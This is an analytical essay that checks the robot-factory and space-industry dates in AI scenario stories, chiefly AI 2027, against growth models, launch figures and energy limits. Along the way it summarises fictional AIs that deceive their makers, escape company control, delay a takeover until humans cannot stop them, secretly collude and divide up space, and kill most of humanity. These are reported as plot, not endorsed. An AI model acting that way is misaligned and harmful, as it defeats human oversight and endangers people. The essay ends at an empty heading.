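# From Robot Factories to Space Industry: Testing the Timelines in AI Scenario Endings

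## What the space endings claim and how they can be checked

A narrative AI forecast is a story, with dates, about how artificial intelligence might develop and affect the world. Some of these stories continue past the arrival of very advanced AI and end in space. In these endings, robot factories fill the Earth, and rockets, off-world mines and satellites around the Sun follow within a few years. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), AI-directed factories are making a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. By 2035, machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and turned it into rings of satellites orbiting the Sun.

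*AI 2027* was published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. The scenario follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over the work of AI research, then splits into two endings in late 2027. In the "race" ending, the company continues with an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and in 2030 that AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control, and rockets start launching around 2030. The two endings share most of an industrial timetable, which readers can test without settling the scenario's other claims.

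### Why the forecasters name dates

Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027, and they do not claim to know when any of this will happen. They give dates anyway because they find most claims about the future too vague to check. With a concrete prediction, anyone can check years later who was right.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, described the trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. A more detailed scenario is less likely to come true as written, but the detail gives other people something definite to dispute. He also described a problem with choosing the likeliest event at every step. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the likeliest outcome each month is that it doesn't happen, so a scenario written this way would never include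 one. Yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three (1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67). The team therefore tried to get the large features right and then filled in particulars that they themselves thought improbable. Lifland gives their guess about the AI's goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

As a result, the dates are of uneven quality. Up to the end of 2026, the authors mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in their story, and they think the pace that year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than the one they chose. At the time of publication, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing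 AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the team expected. He puts the start of space colonization at the very end of the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

The space ending is the part of the scenario furthest from straight-line extrapolation. The scenario's research supplements cover computing power, AI timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security. The rings of satellites get one sentence in the story and a footnote that gives the motive (resources) and names Mercury and the asteroids as sources of material. Anyone who wants to check the claim therefore has to supply most of the working, though that isn't a reason to dismiss it.

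AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* also concedes that a story has no natural way to mark which parts its writers believe. Writing that a government does something "with 38% probability" is awkward, so a scenario follows one path, and firm claims look the same as filler. The paper adds that people who write out an event in painstaking detail may come to think it more likely than it is, an error that psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Readers can't tell from the text whether the satellites of 2035 are a considered estimate or an embellishment.

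Other scenario writers avoid the problem by not forecasting. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures so that officials can test their policies against each. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge them by their numbers.

Calendar years are a clumsy way to check these claims because they mix two uncertainties: when very advanced AI arrives, and how fast industry grows afterwards. Counting from the arrival of superintelligence separates the two. Superintelligence is an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, including physics, engineering and management. In the race ending, it arrives in December 2027. Production of a million robots a month comes about one year after superintelligence, and the rings of satellites come about seven years after it.

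Those intervals still apply if the arrival date of superintelligence changes, and forecasts of that date have been changing. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Their newer forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A 2035 date for satellites around the Sun makes no sense in that scenario, but the claim that they arrive seven years after superintelligence can still be examined.

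### Five stages from factory to swarm

Robot factories on Earth come first. They start a robot economy, in which AI-directed robots build and run factories, mines and power plants with little or no human labour. In *AI 2027*, this economy begins in special economic zones, where governments waive the ordinary rules, and most of its output goes into building more factories.

The key measure of such an economy's growth is its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large. Savings earning 7% interest double in about ten years. *AI 2027* puts the robot economy's doubling time at about one year if it had to rely entirely on its own resources, and at less than that while it can still buy from the human economy.

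The next step is mass launch, measured by payload to orbit, which is the mass of useful cargo that reaches orbit, excluding the rocket itself. Most satellites go to low Earth orbit, the band up to about 2,000 km above the ground. On a globe the size of a basketball, this band would extend less than four centimetres from the surface. A satellite stays there by moving sideways at nearly 8 km per second, so that it keeps falling around the Earth instead of into it.

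Leaving the Earth altogether takes more speed. A ball thrown upward harder takes longer to fall back, and one thrown at escape velocity never does. Ignoring air resistance, escape velocity at the Earth's surface is 11.2 km per second. Cargo bound for the Moon, Mercury or an orbit around the Sun has to come close to or exceed that speed.

Those rockets could carry orbital data centers, which are satellites, or groups of them, that run AI chips on solar power. Neither ending of *AI 2027* includes one, and its future data centers are on the ground. A robot economy could in principle skip this stage and go straight to mining. But orbital data centers need no base on another world, so they could be an early use for large-scale launch.

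The fourth stage is mining and manufacturing off Earth, which avoids having to lift material out of Earth's gravity. Escape velocity at the Moon's surface is only about 2.4 km per second, and energy rises with the square of speed, so launching a kilogram clear of the Moon takes roughly a twentieth of the energy needed to launch it clear of the Earth. An industry that needs trillions of tons of material in space therefore has good reason to get it from somewhere other than the Earth. But somebody must first build mines, smelters and factories in a place with no air, roads or suppliers.

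Finally, a Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A complete swarm would capture most of the Sun's output. The rings in *AI 2027* may capture much less, but *AI 2027* gives only their mass, not the amount of light they collect. That mass, a trillion tons, is about one part in 330 million of the mass of Mercury. The 2035 claim as written would therefore be far easier to fulfill than a claim that the swarm will be finished, and people arguing about "Dyson swarms within a decade" often switch from one claim to the other.

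### Three questions for each stage

A stage can fail because it breaks a law of nature or because it needs more growth than the time allows. It can also fail because the thing that is supposed to grow does not exist yet, even if the growth would be fast enough on paper.

Whether a stage is physically possible is usually the easiest of these to answer, sometimes long in advance. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies AI trends, has the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He derived an equation for the motion of a rocket, which in modern notation reads

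Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with full tanks and m₁ its mass when they are empty. Take escape velocity as the target and ignore losses to air and gravity. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km per second, so the full rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one, which is hard but buildable (and easier in several stages). With an exhaust speed of 1 km per second, which is generous for gunpowder, the ratio is about 73,000. Tsiolkovsky was right about liquid fuel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, and nothing in his equation could have told him that. Epoch AI also admits to having picked its examples for their success, so they prove that such reasoning can work and leave open how often it does.

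Readers can calculate whether the stated growth rate reaches a stage in time if they have a starting quantity N₀, a target and a doubling time T. After t years the quantity is N₀ × 2^(t/T). A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings and a millionfold increase about twenty. The millionfold increase therefore takes about twenty years if the quantity doubles every year, but less than two if it doubles every month. A disagreement about the doubling time can thus determine whether a stage is reached in time. Each doubling time also applies to a particular quantity under particular conditions. A rate that holds for robots in a zone full of existing suppliers may not hold for rocket launches, and is even less likely to hold for smelters on Mercury.

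Forecasters have done the least work on the remaining question, how long the missing technology would take to develop. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular inventions are. The essay proposes defining one technology concretely, stating what the AIs are like (how many, how fast, and with what machinery), and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour.

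How much AI speeds up development depends largely on how the time divides between thinking and everything else. Suppose human engineers would need ten years for a new kind of space factory, with five years for design and analysis and five for building prototypes and running them to see what breaks. AI that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the first five years to eighteen days. The project still takes five years, unless the AI also finds a way to build faster or learn more from each test. *AI 2027* includes a similar bottleneck. In September 2027 of the story, 300,000 copies of an AI work at about 50 times human thinking speed, but overall algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster because the company is short of computing power for experiments. *AI 2027* also treats physical equipment as the limit for robots, but it assumes that superintelligent designers with excellent simulations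 need substantially less real-world trial and error than human experts do. People who accept everything else in the story can still arrive at timelines decades apart, depending on how much less trial and error they think is needed.

Epoch AI reasons from a weaker case to address an objection some readers will raise, that nobody can second-guess a superintelligence any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. It considers a billion AIs, each only about as good as the top human experts. If they could build the technology within a few years, then a billion smarter AIs could too. The opposite result would not settle the question, because a superintelligence might still succeed where the expert-level AIs would fail. But anyone who argues that it would succeed then has to name the ability that makes the difference.

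### Six kinds of evidence

Growth models are equations economists use to calculate how fast output rises when machines replace labour. They can show which doubling times follow from which assumptions, but not whether any given machine will work. The launch record is firmer evidence because it consists of events that have already happened. It establishes the starting point for any doubling and the fastest growth anyone has achieved so far, though it cannot rule out faster growth once robots build the rockets.

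Cost studies of reusable rockets separate the expenses that fall as rockets fly more often from those that don't, but dollar prices are a poor guide to an economy without wages. For computing in orbit, researchers can examine hardware as well as designs. A successful test shows that a chip can run in orbit, but not that a million of them would be worth launching.

For the Moon and Mercury, the evidence is mostly engineering studies. A good study describes a route that breaks no physical law and lists the machines it requires, but readers can't tell from it how many years of failure would come before those machines work. Forecasts record what informed people expect. Precedents, such as the conversion of car factories in the Second World War, show how fast people moved when they had to, but none includes a workforce of superintelligent machines.

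## What the scenarios say, date by date

The race ending in *AI 2027* takes seven years to get from superintelligence to satellites around the Sun. Nearly all of its text covers the first two and a half years, when the industry is still on Earth, and everything after that fits into one paragraph.

### The race ending

Agent-5, the superintelligent AI in this ending, thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so its many copies go through roughly a century of their own history in the first half of 2028. The United States and China are in an arms race by then, and each creates special economic zones to build weapons faster. Investors put in trillions of dollars. AI plans the production, but people still do much of the construction. Workers who have lost their jobs come for the high pay, and the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

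By the end of 2028, the zones make a million new robots a month. Elsewhere, the scenario puts American car production at about a million a month, so the zones now match the American car industry in number of units. The scenario doesn't give the size of the robots, which matters because a million small drones would require far less industrial capacity than a million machines as heavy as cars.

In 2029, the two countries end the arms race by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the old AIs' goals. The first zones are overcrowded by late 2029, and new ones open around the world. Half a sentence adds space to the industrial timetable: drones pour out of the zones, "accelerating manufacturing on the critical path to space exploration." A critical path is the chain of tasks that sets the earliest date at which a project can finish. The wording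 therefore suggests that, two years after superintelligence, space travel is waiting for equipment to be manufactured, and no longer for it to be designed. The scenario doesn't specify the equipment, which could be engines, launch pads, fuel plants or mining robots.

By early 2030, factories have filled every zone, old and new, and much of the ocean. The robot economy can then grow only by taking over areas where people live, so space evidently isn't absorbing its growth yet. For about three months, factories and solar panels spread over prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030, the AI decides the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

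The robots leave Earth only after that. They are spreading through the solar system as the "new decade dawns", which puts their departure between the middle of 2030 and early 2031, or two and a half to three years after superintelligence. The next date is 2035, by which time "trillions of tons of planetary material" orbit the Sun as rings of satellites. The scenario covers the whole journey in two sentences, 35 words in total, and gives only one quantity.

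Even one trillion tons, launched evenly over the five years from 2030 to 2035, comes to more than 6,000 tons per second. An industry that keeps doubling would launch most of its total near the end, so the rate in the last year would be higher still.

It is not entirely clear where this material comes from. The footnote offers Mercury and the asteroids as a substitute source, from which the AI can take material "instead" if the Earth is special to it and has to be preserved. Read literally, the main text would allow some of the trillions of tons to come from the Earth. But in the same paragraph the AI covers the Earth's surface with datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders, so Mercury and the asteroids are the more natural reading.

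The footnote doesn't name the Moon, although a spacecraft can get there in days. The authors don't explain why they left it out. One possible reason is that the Moon has very little carbon or nitrogen, which a robot economy might need.

AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario comes closer to describing a method. In it, the AI kills all humans, continues to industrialise and then "launches Von Neumann probes to colonize space". A Von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. If the AI used such probes, it could send a few to Mercury and let them multiply instead of launching an entire industry from Earth. The full story instead has "robot servitors", and doesn't say whether they can reproduce without supplies from Earth.

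### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with an AI called Safer-4, four months later than in the race ending, but the robot factories still come sooner. The United States and China announce their zones in February, when the best AI is still Safer-3. It is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, but AI 2027 doesn't yet call it superintelligent. AI 2027 reasons that converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The fictional company starts buying factories and projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

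The slowdown ending reaches its figure of a million robots about two months after superintelligence, whereas the race ending takes a year to reach the same figure. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. The slowdown ending's million includes autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and according to a footnote, many of these "robots" can't move and are really new kinds of machine tools. The race ending doesn't define its robots. The two timelines may also simply not have been coordinated. Either way, the interval between superintelligence and mass production of robots is a loose estimate, even within a single work.

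Space first matters in this ending when two AIs bargain over it. In July 2028, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China. It wants computing power and certain kinds of information, and ideally it would gradually colonise the stars for resources. The two AIs agree to split the ownership of space, with the larger share going to Safer-4 because it and its American partners are stronger. They settle the shares through something closer to a game theory calculation than a traditional negotiation. DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of space. To enforce the deal, they design a third AI whose overriding aim is to uphold it, and hardware that can run only that AI.

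The AIs are dividing up places that none of their machines has reached. The deal reflects an expectation that a superintelligence would regard those resources as valuable and obtainable, but it doesn't indicate when they would be obtained. The AI Futures Project's summary puts the Chinese AI's share "in the depth of space", presumably far away.

Fusion power arrives in 2029, along with quantum computers, cures for many diseases and flying cars. The ending doesn't connect fusion to spaceflight. Around 2030, protests in China lead to a coup steered by the AIs on both sides, and countries begin joining a world government under American control. The first rocket launches follow, after which people "terraform and settle the solar system" and get ready to travel further. The ending covers activity in space in only two sentences, which total 16 words and contain no numbers.

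Terraforming a planet means making it habitable for life from Earth, which may well be a bigger job than building the satellite rings. Giving Mars an atmosphere with Earth's surface pressure would take about 4,000 trillion tons of gas. People could live with thinner air, and much of the gas might come from Mars itself, but the figure shows that the wording was not meant as a detailed forecast. The robots in the race ending need only power, parts and raw material, but in this ending people go too, and they also need air, food and shielding from radiation. This ending gives no date for any settlement, so its only checkable claim is that launches begin about two years after superintelligence.

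### How firmly the authors hold these dates

AI 2027 becomes less certain as the story proceeds. In the October 2027 section, just before the story splits, its authors say they are now guessing at the strategies of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They still describe specific events, but they explored many other branches and are "not particularly attached" to this one.

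They think predicting the growth of the robot economy is about as hard as it would have been for the inventors of the steam engine to predict how long a modern car factory takes to make its own weight in cars, and when the first such factory would exist. Their estimate could also be too cautious. In the same passage, they imagine a robot economy that eventually resembles a new kind of algae, doubling twice a day until it covers the oceans, and feeding floating factories that build rockets. Checking whether the slower rates in the story fit its dates requires growth models.

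A footnote in the slowdown ending predicts that the world will keep changing after 2030, and "much more dramatically, by 2035 or so". Safer-3 makes a similar prediction in February 2028, estimating that one or two years of its work could bring decades of progress, and the ten years after that "aeons". By that estimate, rings of satellites by 2035 would be almost modest. But the estimate is a character's opinion, and the scenario doesn't show how Safer-3 arrived at it.

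In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts superintelligence in early 2028, automation of most of the economy by about 2029, and the start of space colonisation around the turn of the decade. That leaves somewhere between two and five years from superintelligence to the first colonising missions, which fits both endings. But he adds that he and other members of the team expected superintelligence to come later than in the story, and that they "also think automation will progress more slowly". Counting the years from superintelligence allows for its later arrival but not for slower automation afterwards, which Alexander doesn't quantify.

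In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 might be able to launch a coup at the end of 2027, but it prefers to gain influence slowly. A footnote explains that starting to colonise space a few years late "only shaves off a tiny sliver of the lightcone", which is everything the AI could ever reach, given that nothing travels faster than light. AI 2027 puts the edge of the galaxy 25,000 light years away, and a five-year delay adds 0.02% to a journey of that length. A failed coup, however, might let humans stop the AI permanently.

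The AI's goals don't require satellites around the Sun by 2035, since 2045 would serve them almost as well. The date must come from an estimate of what the AI's industry could manage. The AI also has less reason to wait once the humans are dead, because waiting no longer makes it safer. That may be why the story speeds up so much after mid-2030.

### Other endings, faster and slower

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a much faster scenario, summarized here from SuperSummary's study guide. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which copies itself out of the company's control and has a cancer-causing virus made. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population has died. A year later, factories are producing humanoid robots to replace the dead. All this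 happens before superintelligence, because Sable isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself without risking its own goals.

Sable solves that problem three years after it emerged and quickly becomes superintelligent. It regards robots and nuclear reactors as primitive and turns to machines the size of molecules. Within about a week, it develops artificial versions of the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins. It uses these to make tiny factories that copy themselves out of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which they can take from the air. The factories can double in number perhaps once an hour.

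Doubling every hour is far faster than the growth in *AI 2027*. One gram of machines would become about a trillion tons after sixty doublings, or two and a half days. Heat then limits growth, rather than how fast the machines can multiply. Sable's fusion reactors multiply until the Earth can't shed their heat fast enough, and Sable boils the oceans for cooling. It surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes bound for other stars.

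Sable hurries because the stars are burning up their fuel and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. AI 2027 starts from much the same picture of the universe, but its AI, Agent-5, is patient. The two stories are compatible because Agent-5 waits while humans could still stop it, and by the time Sable hurries, nobody can.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each of their choices may seem plausible, but it doesn't take many to make the whole path very unlikely. They are more confident about where the paths lead, and *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the ending as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They think it is easier to foresee that a superintelligence would run close to the limits of physics than to foresee which machines would take it there.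 They add that their argument doesn't depend on how close it gets.

The book is therefore evidence about how far its authors think technology could go, but poor evidence about dates. The story gives no dates after the first week of molecular engineering. It also depends entirely on self-copying molecular factories that work in the open air on common elements, which nobody has built. If these are impossible, or need decades of experiments, Sable is left with the same robots and reactors as Agent-5. Anyone defending a schedule of a few years for a Dyson swarm should say whether it assumes molecular factories, because the book's schedule needs them and the one in *AI 2027* doesn't.

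*AI 2040*, the recommendation by AI Futures Project, has no forecast dates, but it complicates measuring timelines from superintelligence. While governments hold superintelligence back, the rest of the economy keeps growing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describes "economic growth roughly doubling every year" during the slowdown (presumably the economy doubles, not its growth rate), with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Ten years of doubling would make the economy a thousand times larger. The robot factories would already be old when superintelligence arrived, and the remaining steps into space could follow much more quickly than in a world that starts with car plants. Sable's androids also come before superintelligence. An interval measured from superintelligence therefore means little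 unless we also know how much industry exists when it arrives.

*AI 2040* also comes with a supplement, *Space Governance Plan*, which the team lists under "Speculative Analysis". The research behind *AI 2027* had nothing on space.

One of the futures in *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, never produces a robot economy that could expand into space. It assumes that companies need years to fit AI into complicated work, because each use requires customisation, security reviews and staff training. Investors lose patience when the promised transformation fails to appear, and the money for huge new AI training facilities dries up. The disagreement with Kokotajlo and his co-authors is therefore about how quickly offices and factories on Earth can adopt AI. Their special economic zones are in effect a response to these delays, since governments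 there waive the rules and an AI trains the staff as they work. If the zones can't remove the delays, every later date in the race ending slips.

People might also stay on Earth because they stop trying to leave. One reader of *A Medium Scenario* took its phrase "We go gently" to mean that humanity stagnates in obscurity, never building Dyson spheres or colonies, until an asteroid or some other disaster wipes it out. We can't tell from growth rates and launch costs whether this will happen, because it depends on what people or their AIs want.

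### The endings side by side

All the endings that reach space leave out the first factory on another world that can make most of its own parts. In the race ending, this factory must appear between the robots' departure in 2030 and the completion of the rings in 2035, but the ending gives no date, place or size for it. The table counts years from the arrival of superintelligence in each story.

| Scenario | Robot factories | Industry or people leave Earth | Satellites around the Sun | Quantities stated | Steps left out |
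|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending (superintelligence in December 2027) | 1 year to a million robots a month; 2 years to overcrowded zones | 2.5 to 3 years | 7 years at most | A million robots a month; trillions of tons around the Sun | Type of rocket and launch rate; first mines and factories off Earth; power supply; share of material from each source |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (April 2028) | About 2 months to a projected million robots a month, counting machine tools | About 2 years | None mentioned | A million robots a month; nothing for space | Everything between the first launches and a settled solar system |
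| SuperSummary, on Yudkowsky and Soares's book (3 years after Sable emerges) | Humanoid robots before superintelligence; about 1 week to artificial ribosomes | No date | No date | Molecular factories doubling perhaps once an hour | How machines and material get off the planets; how long the swarm takes |
| Centre for Future Generations, slow-adoption future | No boom; adoption takes years | – | – | – | – |

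## What growth models imply for the dates

To turn a growth model's doubling time into a date, a forecaster multiplies it by the number of doublings between the start and the target, which is log₂(target ÷ start).

Rockets carried about 2,870 tonnes of payload to orbit in 2025. An industry that launches a trillion tonnes a year would be about 350 million times larger, which takes 28 doublings. That growth would take 28 years at one doubling a year, or just under five years at one doubling every two months.

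*AI 2027* gives a total mass for its satellite rings and no yearly flow. If launches start at F₀ tonnes a year and double every T years, the total launched after t years is

F₀ × (T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

| Starting flow | Target | Doubling every year | Doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,870 tonnes a year | A trillion tonnes a year | 28.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 2,870 tonnes a year | A trillion tonnes in total | 27.8 years | 5.1 years |
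| 1 million tonnes a year | A trillion tonnes a year | 19.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 million tonnes a year | A trillion tonnes in total | 19.4 years | 3.7 years |

Using a cumulative total instead of an annual flow changes the date by about half a year at most. A larger starting flow matters more, but mainly when growth is slow. Starting from a million tonnes a year brings the date forward by more than eight years at the slower growth rate and by 17 months at the faster one.

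In the race ending, the robots have four to four and a half years after leaving Earth to finish the rings. Starting from the 2025 launch rate, they would have to double it about every seven weeks. Starting from a million tonnes a year, they could take about eleven weeks per doubling. If most of the material comes from Mercury, the mining machinery there would have to double instead, and its doubling time could be quite different.

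### Filling the ocean in fourteen months

The growth rate in *AI 2027* doesn't fit the story's own next date. The stated doubling time is a year or a little less, which allows fewer than two doublings in the roughly 14 months between the first month in which a million robots are produced and the time when the zones and much of the ocean are full.

If output doubles every year, it grows 2.2-fold in 14 months. The zones would make about 22 million robots in that time, fewer than the cars American factories make in two years. If the robots were spread evenly over a tenth of the ocean, there would be more than 1.5 square kilometres per robot.

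Factories take up more room than robots, so they are a fairer test. *AI 2027* uses Tesla's Shanghai plant as a yardstick, with 4.5 million square feet of floor and 750,000 vehicles a year. If the robots are as hard to build as cars, a million a month takes 16 such plants, or less than 7 square kilometres. Allow a thousand times as much space for suppliers, mines and power, and the total is about 7,000 square kilometres. A tenth of the ocean is 36 million. Getting there takes a little over 12 doublings, or one every five weeks, starting in January 2029. That is about ten times the stated growth rate. (Without the generous thousandfold allowance, it would be one every 19 days.)

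The appendix on doubling times adds to the puzzle. It describes the story as speeding up economic growth by "about 1.5 orders of magnitude" over a few years, from one doubling every twenty years. That works out at one doubling every seven or eight months, which would make the robot economy less than four times larger by early 2030. At that rate, reaching a trillion tonnes a year would take 18 years. The figure may cover only the first years of the boom, but in the story the oceans fill during those years.

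The authors respond that doubling times could fall much further. They point out that plants and insects can double in weeks, and suggest that sufficiently sophisticated robots might "eventually" do the same. In the story, this has to happen within about a year of superintelligence. Epoch AI calls such biological comparisons weak evidence, because fruit flies show that physical things can double in days, but not that factories can.

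Their other comparison is closer to industry. They scale up from the weight of the Empire State Building to estimate that the Shanghai plant weighs well under a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year, which would mean it makes its own weight in about five months. But the plant makes cars rather than more car plants, and it assembles them from steel, tyres and chips that other factories made, so a sound estimate has to include the suppliers.

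### Where the one-year figure comes from

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of a robot economy into three stages. Its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, labels it a rough note. In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras, much as it does in the zones of *AI 2027*. Better guidance might double what each worker produces, better organisation might triple what firms produce, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double the workforce. Together, these changes would produce a one-off, roughly tenfold increase in output. In the second stage, robots do the physical work, including making more robots. In the third stage, nanotechnology allows very small machines to do the building.

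Forethought's note uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling of the robot stage would take. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital they used, so in principle they could reproduce that capital in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because robots can work through the night and AI management might raise productivity two to four times. The calculation covers only the capital inside factories, and the power stations and mines that supply them need more capital for each dollar they produce.

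The alternative is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it earns back its cost in five months. But that price assumes that the robot's maker can spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years, which is too long in an economy that doubles every year. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to one or two years, then lowers it to about one because AI would also do the engineers' work. These adjustments are as large as the original estimate. The final figure also differs within the note, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" in an appendix. Over seven years, output would grow 128-fold if it doubled every year, but only fivefold if it doubled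 every three years.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does include the suppliers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He replaces the workers with robots and chips and keeps all other technology as it was in 2017. He then uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which these industries can expand if they reinvest everything, and finds that output could double about once a year. Delays in building change this only slightly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder finds that growth after delays is 0.68 a year, or a doubling every twelve months.

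His result has two conditions that matter for the scenarios. One is that fossil fuels supply much of the energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that building the capital for an economy four times today's size, which is only two doublings, would use up most of the world's oil. If the economy then switched to solar and nuclear power instead of burning coal and gas, each doubling would take closer to two years at today's production costs.

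Yearly doubling is also the growth rate of an economy that has already reorganised itself around making machines. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, and Binder expects its first overall doubling to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. The zones in *AI 2027* can grow faster than this at first because they are small and can buy what they lack from the wider economy, but this advantage shrinks as they approach that economy's size. However, Binder assumes AIs that are only as capable as people and invent nothing, so growth could be faster than these estimates.

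The one-year doubling times in *AI 2027*, Forethought and Binder are not independent estimates. *AI 2027* endorses earlier Forethought work on the subject, Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with the idea for its factory estimate, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. The economists Trammell and Korinek support the underlying mechanism, concluding that machines able to make more machines would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not be enough. A model from the research organisation RAND projects a much smaller effect. By 2045, its economy of fully autonomous AI workers is three times as large as one in which AI only assists people, a lead of less than two doublings.

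### How far the doubling time could fall

None of these one-year estimates gets anywhere near satellites around the Sun by 2035. The scenario needs growth that keeps accelerating.

Forethought expects acceleration because goods usually get cheaper to make as an industry produces more of them. If a robot takes half as much effort to make, robots can multiply twice as fast. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of output, and Forethought's range for robots is one to five doublings.

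Small differences here have large effects. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. All 28 doublings would then take less than six years, as would any larger number. If costs, and with them doubling times, halve only after every five doublings, the limit is ten years. Doubling times for real machines can't shrink indefinitely, and Forethought uses animals to guess the minimum. Rat populations in good conditions double in about six weeks. With that minimum, the 28 doublings in the first case take about seven and a half years.

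The timetable in *AI 2027* is therefore possible under a published growth model if robots start multiplying almost as soon as superintelligence arrives and space industry improves as fast as everything else. But this requires extending the learning curve far beyond current production. Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, about 30 doublings beyond the roughly 100,000 that companies have built. Extending its most optimistic curve that far gives an absurd doubling time of less than a second, and Forethought itself puts the minimum at days or weeks. It also warns that one kind of equipment that improves more slowly could hold back the rest.

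Energy is an obvious candidate. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *The Industrial Explosion* may underestimate the minimum doubling time of a solar-powered factory, because building a copy takes energy. The limit depends on energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If payback takes P days, the power supply can't double in less than about 0.69 × P days (the factor is ln 2). Today's large silicon panels have a payback time of about a year.

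In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system to make that time as short as possible. Existing panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for decades. If the number of panels doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder's panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two very thin light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a class of crystal that laboratories already use in solar cells. Robots would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples.

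A square metre of film takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so it generates that much energy in 28 hours. With cables, converters, iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 km of power lines, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it. Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories, which means the system can double no faster than every 13 days. Construction delays lengthen that to 16 days. Doubling times for his four versions of the system range from 9 to 23 days. With factories as heavy as today's, but without the delays, the system could double in 32 days.

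Parts of this design don't exist yet as products. The battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have shown it working only for hundreds of hours. Binder also had the AI model Claude estimate each factory's size and construction time. Even if he is off by a factor of two, energy alone doesn't rule out the five-week doubling that *AI 2027* needs for its oceans.

His figure limits how fast one industry can grow, and the others have limits too. The input-output tables imply that, with today's methods, the whole economy could double in about seven months at best. Making energy free only reduces this to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, whose long supply chains are hard to analyse from first principles.

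### Objections to the growth models

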